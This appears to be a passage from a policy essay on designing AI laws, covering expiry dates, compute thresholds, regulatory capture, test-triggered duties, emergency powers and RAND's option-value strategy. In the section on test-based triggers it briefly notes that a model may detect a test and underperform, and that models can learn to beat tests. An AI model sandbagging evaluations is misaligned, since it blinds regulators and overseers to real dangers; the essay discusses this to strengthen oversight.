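An expiry date makes Congress look at the evidence again and stops a mistaken law from lasting by default. But, as with a pause that lapses by default, opponents can end the law just by blocking a vote. A 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on September 30, 2025, as the federal government shut down, and Congress took six weeks to revive it. An early expiry date also leaves little time to learn how well the law works. If an AI law took effect 18 months after it passed and expired 18 months later, Congress would have to judge it on perhaps a year of results.

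Updating a threshold is faster than passing a new law, and the European Commission can already change the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations without new legislation. But an update can still lag behind technical progress. One estimate cited in MIRI's draft treaty is that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 would be nine times too high after two years, so an agency that takes two years to replace it should choose about 1.1 × 10^25.

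The bigger danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. A small change in a threshold can exempt a particular company's next model, and few voters would notice. Congress could let the agency lower a threshold at once but raise it only after publishing its evidence and hearing objections. An official might still lower a threshold to hurt a company out of favor, so courts should be able to review any change.

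Duties triggered by test results track a model's danger more closely than duties triggered by a compute threshold. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would work partly this way. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require developers to report even an internal model if it showed, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. The same finding could also trigger stronger legal duties, such as improving security, getting outside approval or stopping development.

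This gives companies a reason to test badly. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, and a developer may repeat it until the model passes. If each result is independent, the chance that a dangerous model passes at least once in three attempts is:

1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%

The law should therefore count every attempt and have outsiders run the most important tests. Even honest testers can miss a capability if the model detects the test and underperforms, so this kind of trigger works better when incidents outside the laboratory can also set it off.

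Emergency powers can deal with dangers that testing did not reveal, and they work within days. They are also the easiest legal tool to misuse, partly because a president may never declare the emergency over. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and later presidents have kept it in force for more than 45 years. This is another reason to make an emergency order on AI lapse after a few weeks unless a judge extends it. Officials can also act too late, because they must first learn of the danger.

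Of these devices, test-based duties respond best to new knowledge about a model, and the others can make up for some of their weaknesses. An agency can replace a test that models have learned to beat, and an emergency order can hold a model for a few weeks while outsiders examine it. An expiry date is most useful on the harshest powers, such as a pause or a shutdown. It makes less sense for reporting duties, since Congress would need the reports to decide whether to renew the rest of the law.

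### RAND's case for keeping options open

*Maintaining Freedom of Action*, a RAND strategy paper from September 2026 (Chessen, 2026), applies the idea of option value to all of American AI policy. It presents seven possible strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each depends on unsettled assumptions. A country that commits to a strategy too early or too late loses options.

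Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes the five questions RAND considers most uncertain: whether dangerous AI is close, whether people could coexist with it, whether countries could agree to hold back, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether governments could suppress a rival's program. Which law makes sense depends on the answers. If danger is close and countries can agree, a verified moratorium makes sense. If danger is distant, or people face more danger without advanced AI, the case for moving faster is stronger.

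RAND favors spending money now on things that several strategies need, such as information about frontier systems and computing at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, officials who know how to regulate AI, and emergency plans. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the United States is mostly following the acceleration strategy instead, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

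This is a sound way to choose a first set of laws. Audits, chip registers and incident reports cost little compared with a pause, and a later pause would require all of them. Fist and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and warn that their plan for slowing AI will be impossible to carry out unless preparation starts now. They would also reject measures that put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or that create a regulator others could easily misuse.

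But the government can lose options while it prepares, because developers can publish weights that nobody can recall, and rivals can steal models or build secret data centers. RAND's aim of securing an American advantage may also make it harder to keep open the option of an agreement with China. The strategy needs a way to tell when to commit, because otherwise the government could keep putting off action.

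RAND's researchers do not all take the same position. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient without disrupting American technological progress. Greater resilience would help against sabotage or an arms race, but much less against a system that people could not control.

### Why waiting can be the riskier choice

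Waiting for evidence is sensible if the evidence arrives before the harm and leaves time to respond. Frontier AI may fail on both counts.

A record without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 5%, the probability of three years without one would be about 86%. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, it would be 99.7%. Three such years should therefore barely change anyone's view of which estimate is right. If the yearly chance were 5%, a catastrophe would probably happen before the record was long enough to settle the question.

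Legislation is also slow compared with the technology. Fist and colleagues report that AI's capabilities in cybersecurity are doubling every five months. If Congress passed a law the day after a warning and the law took 18 months to start, capabilities would grow in the meantime by a factor of:

2^(18/5) ≈ 12

The rules would then apply to systems far more advanced than the ones that prompted them. The companies opposing the rules would probably be richer, and more hospitals, banks and government offices would depend on their products. A legislature that is unwilling to act today may find it harder to act later, even with better evidence.

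RAND (2026) argues in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* that the wait-and-see approach to AI has failed to strengthen society or its institutions against shocks. Waiting alone has not produced the staff or tools that a regulator would need.

Early laws can still be bad ones. They can lock in the wrong definition, and an expensive pause that proved unnecessary would make the next warning harder to believe. The case for acting early is also weaker if several smaller accidents are likely to come first, as the break-ins of 2026 suggest. But smaller accidents help only if someone reports them and the law already lets someone act.

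A legislature that considers a pause premature could still pass one now that would take effect only if independent testers found that a model had a specified ability, such as completing most of the steps in AI research without human approval. Legislators would debate the trigger before any company had a finished model to defend, and the pause could start within days of the finding. Testing would have to begin immediately, because the pause would never take effect if nobody checked models for that ability.
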